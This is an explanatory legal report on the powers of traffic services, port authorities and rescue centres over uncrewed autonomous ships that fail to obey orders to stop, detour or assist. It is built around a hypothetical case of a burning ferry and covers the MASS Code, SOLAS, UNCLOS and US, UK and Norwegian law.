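# Rescue and traffic authorities' power over autonomous ships that refuse orders to stop or detour

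## Autonomous ships and the authorities that give them orders

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines an autonomous ship as one that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The code comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that makes the rules for merchant shipping. Some autonomous ships sail with nobody on board. Software steers them, or a person does from a control room ashore, which may be in another country.

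Authorities at sea have long relied on someone being on the bridge. When a traffic service or rescue centre calls the ship by radio, an officer answers, and the ship slows down or turns. The treaties were written with that officer in mind, and IMO acknowledges in the Code's preamble that its existing instruments assume at least a minimum crew on board. Without a crew, it is harder to say who must carry out an order to stop, change route or accept boarding, and what the authority can do if the ship does not comply.

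### How an uncrewed ship is run

The routine work of navigating a ship consists of planning the voyage, keeping track of what is around the ship, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the planned route. Software can do all of this, or a person ashore can take over some of it. The IMO uses the term "autonomous navigation system" for a system that can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions.

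The software may alter course by itself to avoid another vessel, such as a fishing boat, but under IMO's Code it should not be able to use or modify a voyage plan until the master has approved it. A rescue centre's request for a ten-mile detour would normally change the plan, so the master would have to approve it.

The person ashore, called the remote operator, works in a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those required by IMO's convention on seafarers' training. A ship may have more than one approved centre, but only one place can have control at a time. One centre can also look after several ships, so an order meant for one ship may reach somebody who is busy with another. Japan's MEGURI 2040 trials used four ships and two centres, according to IMO's *Report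 of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*.

The master ranks above the operator and is the one person legally responsible for the ship at a given time. If nobody is on board, the master may also be ashore. The ship and the people ashore depend on a communications link, and if it fails, the ship may have to enter a predefined fallback state, such as holding position.

### Who decides and who is on board

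Autonomy concerns who makes a ship's decisions, and it varies separately from crewing, which concerns who is physically on board. People often use "autonomous" and "uncrewed" interchangeably despite this difference.

| | People on board | Nobody on board |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides | The software navigates and the crew supervise it | The software navigates and a remote operator supervises it from ashore |
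| A person ashore decides | A remote operator steers while the crew do other work | A remote operator steers an empty ship |

IMO calls these modes of operation, and a ship can change from one to another during a voyage. It might leave port under remote control and cross open water under software control. Under the preamble, a ship is a MASS if it uses technology "augmenting or replacing functions otherwise performed by onboard crew". More automation does not by itself turn a conventional ship into a MASS. The distinction is somewhat imprecise, because an ordinary autopilot also takes over something a helmsman would do. In practice, the ship's own government decides whether the existing rules are enough or the Code is needed.

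The trouble with orders lies in the right-hand column, where ships have nobody on board. Under IMO's Code, if anyone is on board, the master is too, and a coast guard officer can talk to that master much as before. Ships with nobody on board are still rare. When IMO (2026) announced the Code, it described the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, though more and more trials are succeeding. Michael Kei, a vice president at ABS, an American society that surveys and certifies ships, sees the industry moving away from the early idea of the fully unmanned ship. Kei (2026) says in *MASS Momentum* that a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations is more realistic, with people still involved on board or ashore. Under the Code, every autonomous ship should have a human master, on board or ashore, with the means to intervene.

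### The bodies that may give orders

A rescue coordination centre is the shore body that organises search and rescue in a sea region. The coast guard often runs it, though in some countries the navy does. Because the centre may be far from the emergency, it can appoint an on-scene coordinator to direct the ships and aircraft taking part. The coordinator may be the commander of a rescue vessel or, early on, the master of the first suitable merchant ship to arrive. The operator of an uncrewed ship could therefore end up taking directions from the master of another merchant ship.

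A vessel traffic service (VTS) is a government service that monitors ships in a defined area and gives them information, advice, warnings and instructions. A harbour master directs the movement of ships in a port and usually in its approaches. The nearest equivalent in the United States is the Captain of the Port, a Coast Guard officer. These officers have already had to deal with uncrewed craft. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard had found several uncrewed-vessel operations in and near major West Coast port approaches whose operators had not coordinated with the Captain of the Port. The Coast Guard "strongly recommends" early notice rather than requiring it. An officer cannot direct a craft without knowing that it is there and who is running it.

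Unlike the bodies ashore, coast guard vessels and warships can go alongside a ship and put people on board. Whether they may do so depends on the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which sets States' powers over ships in each sea zone. The two States that matter most are the flag State, where the ship is registered, and the coastal State, off whose coast it is sailing. The flag State certifies the ship and has primary jurisdiction over it. The coastal State's powers shrink with distance from shore.

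Some countries also have a government salvage representative, an official who can make decisions for the State when a damaged ship threatens serious pollution. In the United Kingdom, this is the Secretary of State's Representative (SOSREP). The official is mainly concerned with the damaged ship, but dealing with it may require keeping other traffic away.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. The same coast guard may run the rescue centre, staff the traffic service and own the patrol boat. The legal power behind its messages depends on the role in which it is acting.

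A salvor, firefighter or engineer at the scene acts with the authority of the body that sent them, and "rescue engineer" is not a legal office. A salvage engineer hired by the owner of a burning ship can give instructions about that ship, within the contract, but has no power over a passing container ship. If the rescue coordination centre asks the engineer to relay an instruction to the container ship, the operator ashore should treat it as an instruction from the centre.

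### Status and scope of the MASS Code

The Code came out of nearly a decade of talks, legal work and trials at sea. IMO's working group had finished the search and rescue chapter by the Maritime Safety Committee's 109th session, in December 2024, according to MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code*. The committee adopted the whole Code at its 111th session, in May 2026, as resolution MSC.595(111). The Code has applied since 1 July 2026 but is voluntary, so IMO invites governments to implement it but cannot make them.

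IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030. It would enter into force on 1 January 2032 through the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. Several delegations at the May session called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. According to IMO's report of the session, the working group also thought 2032 was ambitious, but it kept 2030 as the target for adoption and accepted that it might have to revisit the date.

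Between the two versions comes a trial period that IMO calls the experience-building phase, in which States collect evidence on how the voluntary Code works. The committee agreed in May to hold this phase but did not agree what it would consist of, because the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework. That job passed to the 112th session, which IMO's *Circular Letter No.5240* (2026) sets for 14 to 18 December 2026. As of 5 December, the framework was still undecided. The working group's draft instructions for the December session also include a reporting template and a data repository. Until the committee settles the template, it will be unclear whether States will have to record an order that a ship failed to carry out.

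Autonomous ships are still subject to the law even though the Code is voluntary. IMO wrote the Code to supplement SOLAS and its other instruments, and the Code requires the use of these ships to conform to UNCLOS. Its chapter on operations is based on the understanding that an autonomous ship "does not have any privilege over conventional ships", so the Code does not excuse an autonomous ship from an order that a conventional ship would have to obey.

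The Code covers only cargo ships to which chapter I of SOLAS applies, together with their remote operations centres, where the flag State's government considers compliance with the other instruments impracticable or insufficient. Chapter I mainly covers ships on international voyages and excludes cargo ships below 500 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume), though IMO asks governments to apply the Code to those smaller ships "as far as practicable". The Code also excludes passenger ships, cargo high-speed craft, warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships used only for non-commercial service. These limits exclude a good part of the autonomous ships that have been tried on the water. *Developments with Autonomous Ships* (2022), a list of trials that IALA, the international body for navigation aids, drew up from the viewpoint of traffic services, includes passenger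 ferries, a ten-metre tug and a three-ton survey ship.

Coastal States keep some discretion over autonomous ships. During the May debate, one State reiterated its right to regulate their entry into its waters. The adopting resolution urges governments to facilitate these ships only if satisfied that the ships comply with the Code and with any additional safety measures needed in their own jurisdictions. Delegates had asked whether the flag State or the coastal State should issue certificates for ships still under test. The final text assigns this to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag State's government. A ship may therefore be tested off a State's coast under a certificate that another government issued.

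The Code's most telling definition for the authorities described above is that of "third parties", meaning "persons or entities that are not involved in the operations of the MASS" or of its remote operations centre but are engaging with it. The examples include vessel traffic services, ports, pilots, maintenance workers and people in distress, so a government service is in the same class as a person in the water. The list does not name rescue coordination centres or coast guards, but it is open-ended and they fit the description.

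IMO's Code provides for third parties to communicate with an autonomous ship and its remote operators, but does not give them control of the ship. A remote operations centre should have reliable means of contacting third parties. The ship's systems should allow coordination with outside responders to a security incident and give them enough information to stay safe. Outside firefighters should get relevant data and a communication link to both the ship and the centre. Remote operators should also be able to send and receive "information/commands" between the centre, the ship and third parties, which is the closest the Code comes to providing for outside orders. The Code does not take away any power that a traffic service or coast guard already has, since those powers come from UNCLOS, SOLAS and national law.

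### Whether any autonomous ship has refused an order

No refusal of an order by an autonomous merchant ship seems to be on public record as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the problem is small, because there are few such ships and they have had few occasions to refuse orders. The incidents on record involve small craft and problems other than refusal. On Lake Erie, an uncrewed research vessel of NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, collided with a recreational boat. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that investigators found the vessel hard to detect and not properly monitored. British authorities are investigating a collision on 19 September 2025 between the uncrewed survey vessel X-18 and a crew transfer vessel in a North Sea wind farm, according to the trade publication Riviera. In CHIRP's *Collision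 Regulations and autonomous maritime vessels*, a report to a confidential safety programme, a mariner on a large ship describes meeting two small uncrewed craft in the North Atlantic. Radar showed both at seven nautical miles, but they were hard to see even in mild conditions, and the large ship altered course for the second.

An operator who is not watching an uncrewed ship may not be listening for orders either. However, none of these accounts describes an uncrewed craft ignoring an order.

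The only documented refusals involve ships with crews. The US Coast Guard pursued the tanker Bella 1 for weeks, and on 12 June 2026 its captain pleaded guilty in a federal court to disobeying Coast Guard orders, according to The Maritime Executive's *Master of Shadow Fleet Tanker Pleads Guilty to Not Obeying USCG Orders*. The authorities could bring that captain before a judge, but the captain of an uncrewed ship may be in a country that neither registered the ship nor gave the order.

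### The running case

A hypothetical case can test the rules. A 120-metre container ship is sailing off the coast of a State other than its flag State. Nobody is on board. Software is navigating, and the remote operator and the master are in a centre in a third country. Five nautical miles away, a ferry is on fire and people are in the water.

The ship is making 14 knots, or 432 metres a minute, so it covers its own length in about 17 seconds. If it is on course for the ferry, it will get there in a little over 21 minutes. If finding out whom to call took five minutes, the ship would travel 2,160 metres in that time, more than a nautical mile.

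The ship then receives four orders. The traffic service tells it to stop, and then to detour around the area. The rescue coordination centre, which is short of vessels, tells it to go and help. A coast guard vessel then tells it to accept a boarding party. The orders conflict, which can easily happen when a fire is spreading and several authorities are involved, and each has a different legal basis.

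The elements of this case already exist. China's Zhi Fei, a 110-metre container ship, was on IALA's list by January 2022. A foreign uncrewed vessel, the 24-metre Reach Remote 1, inspects offshore gas infrastructure in British waters. Norway's maritime authority certified it, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) describes how the two countries' regulators worked out a route to approval. The regulators had time to do that in advance, but the duty officer at the traffic service has 21 minutes and sees only a dot on a screen that keeps moving after the order to stop. The officer cannot tell from the shore whether the operator did not hear, the master refused, the software rejected the command, or the link is down.

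## Orders from traffic and port authorities to stop, wait or change route

When a traffic service tells an uncrewed container ship to stop, whether the ship has to obey depends on the kind of message and on whether the service has legal power over ships in that position.

### The four kinds of message

A traffic service sends four kinds of message, and only an instruction is an order. Under IMO's *Vessel Traffic Service (VTS) Standard Phrases*, part of a phrasebook of radio English for seafarers, the speaker can start a message with a word, which IMO calls a message marker, that shows its kind.

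| Marker | What the sender conveys | What it obliges the ship to do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Observed facts, such as another ship's movements | Nothing specific; the master decides what follows from it |
| Advice | A recommendation | The master should consider it carefully but may decide otherwise |
| Warning | A danger | The master should attend to the danger at once and decides how to respond |
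| Instruction | An order based on a regulation | The master must comply unless there are safety reasons against it, and must report those reasons |

In the running case, "ferry on fire five miles ahead of you" is information and "people in the water on your track" is a warning. Neither is an order, but a master who sailed on anyway would have trouble explaining it afterwards. IALA's *Provision of a VTS* (2021) notes that ships are expected to take information, advice and warnings into account under Resolution A.1158(32), IMO's current guidelines for traffic services. IALA's *Revision of Guideline 1089* (2020) refers to a legal obligation on the recipient of an instruction.

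IMO recommends that every message make clear whether it is an instruction, advice or another kind of message, but lets the speaker decide whether to use a marker such as "instruction". A duty officer in a hurry may just say "stop your vessel". An officer on a ship's bridge would hear the urgency, and would ask if in doubt. Software that sorted messages by their markers might classify the same words as advice. A remote operator can ask whether the message is an instruction, and would do well to start slowing down before the answer comes.

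### Stating the result and leaving the manoeuvre to the master

Shore authorities could direct ships closely only once they could see them on radar. Liverpool opened the first harbour surveillance radar in July 1948, and Long Beach, California, followed in March 1950, according to IMO's *Vessel Traffic Services*. Some people in shipping feared that the new services would intrude on the master's job. When IMO adopted its first full guidelines in 1985, it made clear that the master still decided how to navigate and manoeuvre the ship.

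Under IMO's *Guidelines for Vessel Traffic Services* (1997), an instruction to a ship should state only the result that the traffic service wants, and leave the course and engine movements to the master or pilot on board. IMO replaced those guidelines in December 2021 with resolution A.1158(32), under which the master still has "ultimate responsibility for all aspects of the operation of the ship".

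An officer ashore would tell a ship to "keep two miles clear of the ferry" rather than "steer 045", because the officer can see the whole area on radar but doesn't know how quickly the ship turns, what state its engine is in or whether a small boat is close alongside.

The practice suits uncrewed ships fairly well. Once the master has approved the change of plan, navigation software can keep the ship out of a specified area, and nobody outside the remote operations centre needs to operate the controls.

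An order to stop is hard to interpret because it could mean stopping the engine and drifting, holding position under power, or anchoring. During a rescue, a drifting ship may end up among people in the water, while one holding position has propellers turning near them. A bridge officer would look at the wind and work out what the traffic service wanted. A remote operator with good enough cameras and sensors can do the same, but software that treats "stop" as one fixed command cannot. "Do not go within two miles of the ferry" would be a better instruction for any ship, especially one with nobody on board.

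### Where an instruction gets its force

The treaty rule on traffic services is regulation 12 of chapter V of SOLAS (V/12). Governments undertake to arrange these services where they think the volume of traffic or the degree of risk justifies them, and to follow IMO's guidelines wherever possible. They must also try to make ships flying their own flag comply with traffic services. V/12 does not directly require a ship to obey an instruction from a traffic service.

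That obligation comes from national law. Under Resolution A.1158(32), each government should create a legal basis for its traffic services and appoint an authority to oversee them. The authority should then set up a system for dealing with violations. *MGN 401 (M+F) Amendment 3 Navigation* (2022), the British government's guidance on the subject, also lists a duty for the flag State to take appropriate action when it hears that one of its ships has not complied. This could matter a good deal for an uncrewed ship whose master is in a third country, since the flag State issued the ship's certificates, but it won't help within 21 minutes.

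V/12 also limits mandatory traffic services to a State's territorial sea, which extends at most 12 nautical miles from the baseline, normally the low-water line along the coast. Beyond that, a State can run a service in connection with a routeing or reporting system that IMO has adopted, or offer information and advice to ships that choose to take part. A mandatory reporting system can oblige a ship to give its position, but this duty does not itself require the ship to stop when told. V/12 does not change the special rules for international straits and archipelagic sea lanes, so a State may have less power there even close to its coast.

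### United States

The US Coast Guard runs traffic services under a statute, govinfo's *Vessel traffic services*, that requires it to make appropriate vessels in a service's area use or comply with the service. The detailed rules are in *Vessel Traffic Management* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Under section 161.11, a traffic service may issue directions to improve safety or protect the environment. It may also set the times at which vessels enter, move within or leave the area in fog, bad weather, congestion or other hazardous circumstances, which would surely include a burning ferry with people in the water.

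A "VTS User" must comply, "subject to the exigencies of safe navigation". The term covers the vessel and its owner, operator, charterer, master or whoever is directing its movement, provided that the vessel is subject to certain radio, reporting or tracking requirements. A remote operator clearly fits the words "person directing the movement". The user must also listen on the service's radio frequency, answer promptly when hailed and speak English. The requirement to carry a copy of the rules on board for ready reference fits less well, because it applies even when nobody is aboard.

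The Captain of the Port has a separate power. Under section 160.111 of eCFR's *Ports and Waterways Safety*, this officer may order a vessel to operate or anchor as directed on any of three grounds:

- The officer has reasonable cause to believe that the vessel is breaking a regulation, law or treaty.
- The vessel does not meet certain operating conditions.
- The order is justified for safety because of weather, visibility, congestion, another temporary hazard or the vessel's own condition.

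The ferry fire would fall under the third. Traffic service staff can exercise much of this power within their area, including ordering a participating vessel to anchor, so the duty officer does not have to reach the Captain of the Port first.

Everyone who has notice of a Captain of the Port's order must comply with it. But unless a treaty provides otherwise, the power does not normally extend to a foreign ship that is only passing through the territorial sea (innocent passage) and is neither bound for a US port nor coming from one. The officer can therefore give orders to a foreign container ship heading for Los Angeles, but generally not to one that is only passing through on its way to Mexico.

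One of the operating conditions assumes that a ship has a crew. The Captain of the Port may prohibit a tank vessel from operating if it has no English-speaking deck officer on the navigation bridge while under way. An uncrewed tanker could not meet this condition, even if its operator spoke fluent English. The condition does not apply to the container ship in the running case, which is not a tank vessel.

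Govinfo's *Title 46—Shipping* sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation, with each day counting separately. eCFR's *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* raises that maximum to $117,608. A wilful and knowing violation is a class D felony, which carries up to six years in prison. The government can also seek an injunction, refuse the ship entry to US ports or have its departure clearance withheld.

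It can also recover the civil penalty from the ship itself, through a court in any US district where the ship is. For an uncrewed ship this is probably the most useful of these sanctions because it doesn't depend on finding the master, though the ship must come within reach of a US court.

### United Kingdom

British powers are split between the ports and central government. Most traffic services belong to statutory harbour authorities, which have legal duties and powers over a defined harbour. Under the *Marine Navigation Act 2013*, an authority designated by the government may issue harbour directions to ships in, entering or leaving its harbour. These directions can cover movement, mooring, equipment and manning. Because they can cover manning, a designated port could perhaps use one to require an uncrewed ship to take people on board before entering.

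Harbour directions are more like local rules than orders given over the radio. They can apply to all ships or only to certain kinds of ship, places or circumstances. The harbour master also has an older power to direct ships under an Act of 1847, and that power takes precedence if the two conflict. The ship's master must make sure the ship complies with harbour directions. Breaking one without reasonable excuse is an offence with a maximum fine of £2,500 (level 4 on the British scale), a small sum for a company that runs container ships.

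A traffic service's area may extend beyond the harbour limits, but harbour powers do not automatically apply there. MGN 401 advises authorities to consider the legal basis for managing the outer part. A ship five miles from shore could well be on the duty officer's screen but outside the harbour authority's jurisdiction.

SOSREP, the government's salvage representative, can help fill this gap by using powers in a schedule to the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995*. One power, in *Direction following accident*, applies to a ship that has had an accident, which here means the ferry. A second power covers any ship if a direction is necessary for the safety of that ship, other ships, people or property, or to prevent or reduce pollution. SOSREP could use this second power to direct the container ship, which has had no accident.

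According to *UK Powers of Intervention*, a government summary, such a direction can forbid a ship from taking a specified route or order it to leave British waters. The power applies only out to 12 nautical miles.

SOSREP can address this second kind of direction to the owner or a person in possession of the ship as well as to the master, so SOSREP can still legally give one when nobody is on the bridge. The schedule also lets officials board a ship to serve a direction, but this would achieve little if nobody is aboard to receive it, and emailing the owner would be more useful.

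Disobeying a direction is an offence under the *Safety Directions* schedule of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995*. The accused has a defence if they prove either that they tried as hard as they could to comply, or that they reasonably believed complying would involve a serious risk to human life. Danger to the ship or its cargo alone would not be enough. The punishment is a fine, for which the Act states no upper limit.

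Evidence for any prosecution should be fairly easy to obtain. British traffic services should keep their radar picture and their radio and telephone recordings for at least 30 days. These records can show what the officer said and when, and how the ship moved afterwards, but not what happened inside the remote operations centre.

### Norway

The Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre container ship built for autonomous operation between ports in southern Norway, needs permission from the traffic centre at Brevik to enter the area, leave port or anchor. According to IALA, the centre can attach conditions, such as a departure time or a route. The Bastø Fosen VI, a ferry with automated berthing, needs the same kind of permission from the centre at Horten.

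Requiring permission to leave port has an advantage over relying on orders when ships are uncrewed. A ship that cannot be reached stays at the quay because it has no permission to leave, whereas under a system of orders it would keep moving until somebody reached it. If it sails without permission, it is in breach, and the traffic centre does not have to prove that anyone heard an order.

The advantage mostly disappears once the ship is under way. If a ferry catches fire after the centre has approved the route, the centre has to reach the operator and change the terms, much as an American or British service would have to issue a new instruction. Horten's staff have practised communicating with the ship control room in simulator sessions for ASKO's planned container shuttle across the Oslo fjord.

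### The US Coast Guard's 2026 notice

A traffic service can set conditions only for ships it knows about. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026), an internal work instruction dated 1 June, advises Captains of the Port to evaluate uncrewed operations in their areas and, where warranted, to restrict them until they have assessed the risks. It is the policy behind the mid-2026 notice on uncoordinated operations near West Coast ports. An operator who gives no notice of its operations risks delays or an order to stop them.

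The Coast Guard lists topics to discuss with operators, and the most useful is an after-hours emergency contact for the owner, operator or remote control centre. In the running case, having that phone number on file would save most of the five minutes spent finding out whom to call. The list also covers how the operator can intervene, what the vessel does when it loses communications and how it will comply with COLREG, the collision regulations.

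The work instruction is guidance and does not itself impose legal duties. In it, the Coast Guard acknowledges that no specific regulatory framework addresses autonomous technology on uninspected vessels, which include many small survey craft. Regulations exist for inspected vessels, but they do not specifically address remote or highly autonomous operation. The work instruction does not implement the MASS Code either. It carries weight because the Captain of the Port already has the power to issue orders, which an operator must obey even while appealing them.

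The guidance does not cover government vessels that are not in commercial service. It also excludes uncrewed research craft up to 35 feet long that are owned or chartered by NOAA, the agency involved in the Lake Erie collision. The Captain of the Port can still intervene if one of these craft raises an immediate safety or security concern.

### Departing from an instruction for safety

Suppose a loaded tanker is following half a mile behind the container ship when the order to stop arrives. With its engine full astern, the container ship might stop within 1,800 metres. The tanker might need much more distance and could run into it. A competent master would turn out of the tanker's way before slowing down, and would explain this to the traffic service.

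SOLAS regulation V/34-1 protects that decision by barring the owner, the charterer, the operating company and "any other person" from preventing or restricting the master from doing what the master's professional judgement finds necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. The regulation is best known for protecting masters from commercial pressure, but "any other person" is broad enough to include an officer in a traffic centre. Similarly, under Resolution A.1158(32), ships should comply with instructions unless there are safety or environmental reasons not to.

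This right covers only what is necessary for safety, so the tanker astern justifies turning before slowing down, but not carrying on towards the ferry at 14 knots. American law explicitly limits a user who cannot safely comply to deviating only as far as necessary to avoid endangering people, property or the environment, and requires the user to report the deviation as soon as practicable.

Software cannot invoke V/34-1 in its own name, because the right belongs to the master and the MASS Code requires the master to be human. How much that matters depends on what the master did. If the software acts as a lookout, detecting the tanker and alerting the master, who then decides to turn, the regulation applies as it would on any ship.

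The case is harder if the master had approved a rule in advance, such as never making an emergency stop with another ship close astern, and the software applied it. A court might treat the rule like the standing orders that masters already leave for the officers who keep watch while they sleep. But a watch officer can notice when a standing order doesn't fit the situation. The argument for accepting the rule would be stronger if it were specific and the master had understood how the software would apply it.

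If the link is down and the software turns the ship based on its own calculations, no master has exercised judgement about the order, so V/34-1 does not cover the turn, even if it was excellent seamanship. The wording of national law then becomes important. In the eCFR rules, the "user" who may deviate can be the vessel itself, so on a literal reading an uncrewed ship could qualify without a human decision, although the drafters in 1994 almost certainly used "vessel" as shorthand for the people running it. The British defence of reasonable belief would be harder to use, because the accused must have held the belief, and a master cut off from the ship may have had none.

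The duty to report also poses a practical problem. For several minutes, an officer at the traffic centre may not be able to tell whether a ship is turning for a good reason or ignoring the order. An automatic message giving the reason for the turn would let the officer distinguish the two, even if the master had to confirm the reason later.

V/34-1 can also count against a shipowner. If the company has set up the control system so that the master ashore cannot promptly slow or turn the ship, it has arguably restricted the master in the way the regulation forbids.

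### The running case at three distances from shore

Five nautical miles from shore, the ship is in the territorial sea, where the coastal State may regulate traffic and make its traffic service mandatory. If the State has used that power and the ship is in the service's area, the instruction to stop is binding. In the United States, the officer would check whether the ship was bound for an American port. In the United Kingdom, the officer would check whether the ship was within harbour limits and, if it wasn't, might need to turn to SOSREP. In a Norwegian traffic area, the ship would be subject to the traffic centre's conditions.

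The ferry is five nautical miles (9,260 metres) ahead. IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a ship of this type about 15 of its own lengths, or 1,800 metres, for an emergency stop. The ship therefore has to begin stopping within about 17 minutes, and much sooner if people have drifted away from the ferry.

The later detour order replaces the order to stop because both come from the same service. Passing two miles to one side of the ferry and returning to the original track five miles beyond it would add about 0.8 nautical miles, or a little over three minutes at 14 knots. An owner would find it hard to argue that this was too great a burden. A master who has a safety reason to pass on the other side can say so and still achieve the result the officer wanted.

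Twenty nautical miles from shore, the ship is outside the territorial sea. It may be in the contiguous zone, which extends to 24 nautical miles, but the State's extra powers there concern customs, tax, immigration and health laws. The traffic service can inform, advise and warn. Using the word "instruction" gives the officer no extra legal power, and for a foreign ship the order to stop is in effect strong advice.

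The coastal State has more leverage over a ship bound for one of its ports than over one that is only passing by. The United States, for instance, may require some vessels to report from beyond its 12-mile limit as a condition of entry. A master who ignored the traffic service could expect difficulties when later asking for a berth.

A hundred nautical miles from shore, the ship is probably beyond the range of the traffic service's radar and ordinary VHF radio, so the message would have to come by satellite or through another ship. If the coastal State has claimed an exclusive economic zone, it controls fishing and other resources there, but foreign ships keep their freedom of navigation. The traffic service cannot issue a binding order to stop or detour at that distance. The flag State could, because it has authority over its ship wherever it sails, but the coastal State would have to reach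 the right official and persuade them within 21 minutes.

COLREG and good seamanship still require the master to avoid the ferry and the people around it at any distance from shore, even without an order. The master must also help people in distress, and a rescue centre can requisition the ship for that purpose well beyond the 12-mile limit.

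## Orders from rescue services to divert and help people in distress

The master's duty to help people in distress begins when the master hears of the emergency, even if no rescue centre has given an order. The centre can then choose among the ships that have answered and require the chosen ones to help. Three treaties set out these rules in slightly different terms, according to the Cranston Inquiry's *Legal Framework* (2025), a paper from a British public inquiry into deaths in the English Channel. Some of the differences matter a good deal for ships with nobody on board.

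### UNCLOS article 98

Article 98 of UNCLOS obliges each State to require the masters of its ships to help anyone found at sea in danger of being lost. The State must also require them to go to the rescue of people in distress with all possible speed once they know of the need, as far as this can reasonably be expected of them. Both requirements apply only so far as the master can meet them without serious danger to the ship, the crew or the passengers.

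Halog, in *(No) Help in Sight?*, traces the duty to help people in distress at sea to an English judgment of 1880, which held that the law should not penalise someone who performs a contract late because they stopped to help. The Salvage Convention of 1910 then obliged every master to help "everybody, even though an enemy". Heidar, a judge of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, says the duty applies to all vessels and all areas of the sea. That general statement includes no exemption for uncrewed ships, although the treaties were written before such ships existed.

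Neither UNCLOS nor SOLAS sets a penalty for a master who fails to help, as the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List notes. Any penalty has to come from national law, usually the flag State's.

### SOLAS V/33

The working rules are in SOLAS regulation V/33. RYA's *SOLAS V regulations for pleasure vessels*, a British guide for yacht skippers, reproduces the full wording. The regulation works in four steps:

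1. The master of a ship at sea that is in a position to help must go with all speed on learning "from any source" that people are in distress. If possible, the master tells them or the rescue service that the ship is coming.
2. A master who is unable to go, or who considers it unreasonable or unnecessary in the special circumstances, must enter the reason in the log and inform the rescue service.
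3. The rescue service, or the master of the ship in distress, may requisition one or more of the ships that answered the alert. It should first consult their masters as far as possible.
4. The master of a requisitioned ship must comply by continuing to proceed with all speed.

Masters may leave once they learn that the rescue service has requisitioned other ships instead of theirs and that those ships are complying. A requisitioned ship must assist until the people in distress, the rescue service, or the master of another ship that has reached those people reports that help is no longer needed.

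The second step leaves the decision to the master, but the fourth does not. A master with a good reason to stay away should therefore state it during the consultation. After the requisition, the master would have to rely on the danger exception in UNCLOS or the safety discretion in V/34-1.

Under the regulation, somebody should also consider whether going to help would be unreasonable. Software that discards distress alerts from beyond a certain range does not make that assessment, even if it records a clear entry in the log.

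### The Search and Rescue Convention

The maritime search and rescue treaty mostly binds governments. IMO's *Amendments to the International Convention on Maritime Search and Rescue* (1998), which replaced most of the treaty's annex, requires governments to set up rescue coordination centres with trained staff on duty around the clock. Each centre should have ready access to the position, course and speed of ships in its area that may be able to help, and to information on how to contact them. For an uncrewed ship, the useful contact is the remote operations centre.

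The convention defines a rescue as recovering people in distress, meeting their immediate medical and other needs, and taking them somewhere safe. A ship with no crew could struggle with all of these tasks, but the definition covers the whole operation, which several ships, boats and helicopters can share. V/33 requires a master to go to people's "assistance", and a ship can assist without completing every part of the rescue.

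### Whether having no crew excuses the ship

The argument for excusing uncrewed ships is that the duty to assist binds masters, and these ships have no master on board. They also have nobody to throw a line, launch a boat or lift a person over the rail. UNCLOS requires only what can reasonably be expected, which, on this argument, does not include a rescue by a ship with no one aboard. Halog cites several legal scholars who argue along these lines for a lower standard.

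The argument that the duty to assist applies only if the master is on board is weak. SOLAS regulation V/33 applies to "the master of a ship at sea", which requires the ship to be at sea but does not say where the master must be, and neither does UNCLOS. The MASS Code allows a master ashore and expects that person to comply with the SOLAS rules on assistance.

An autonomous ship can do a lot for people in distress even if it has no crew to lift them aboard. It can stop upwind so that its hull shelters survivors from wind and waves, which sailors call making a lee. It can relay messages from a lifeboat whose handheld radio doesn't reach the shore, light the water with its deck lights or release life rafts. Its cameras can help a helicopter crew find people. An operator ashore can do all of this if the ship carries suitable remote-controlled equipment.

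Making a lee is probably the hardest of these. A stopped container ship's high side catches the wind, so the ship drifts towards the people it is sheltering. Using the propeller to hold it off endangers anyone in the water. The operator would need fine control at low speed and a clear view close alongside, and a slow or intermittent link might rule the manoeuvre out.

According to Halog, shelter and lighting would not always be enough. Halog reads "render assistance" in article 98 broadly, but takes going to the rescue to mean actively saving people, which includes taking them on board, giving them food, water and medical treatment, and bringing them ashore. Designers could fit an uncrewed ship with devices that let people board from the water and a space stocked with food, water and basic medical supplies. Halog accepts that nobody could provide active medical care on board.

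The disagreement is then about what "reasonably" covers. Halog argues that a duty to rescue implies a duty to prepare, since otherwise an owner could escape it by building a ship that cannot rescue anyone. A flag State that requires no preparation would fail in its own obligation. On this view, the real objection to requiring preparation is cost, and Halog does not think commercial considerations can outweigh a duty to save lives.

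This argument is persuasive for ships not yet built. It is less useful for a master already responsible for a ship without rescue equipment, who cannot install a boarding ladder on the way to a rescue. The State or the owner may be at fault for the design even if the master does everything possible during the emergency. The master must still offer whatever help the ship can give.

Under the danger exception, more can arguably be expected of an uncrewed ship, at least in one respect. It has no crew or passengers to protect, so only serious danger to the ship itself could excuse it from helping. A master might reasonably take an uncrewed ship closer to smoke than a crewed one, provided its cargo does not put the survivors at greater risk.

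### Ships that never answer

V/33 lets the rescue service requisition ships "which answer the distress alert". Read literally, this power does not cover a ship that never answers. A crewed ship could also avoid requisition by staying silent, but someone on the bridge would have to decide to do so. An uncrewed ship might be silent because of a software setting, a failed link or an operator who is busy with another vessel.

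Silence does not remove the master's first duty under V/33, which is to go and help. A call from a traffic service or a picture from the ship's own camera can trigger that duty, just as a formal distress alert can. But the duty arises only if the master receives the information, and V/33 does not say whether receipt by the ship's equipment counts as receipt by the master. If an alert reaches the ship's radio but nobody ashore, the master may be able to argue that no duty arose. A court might be unsympathetic if the company had chosen not to forward alerts.

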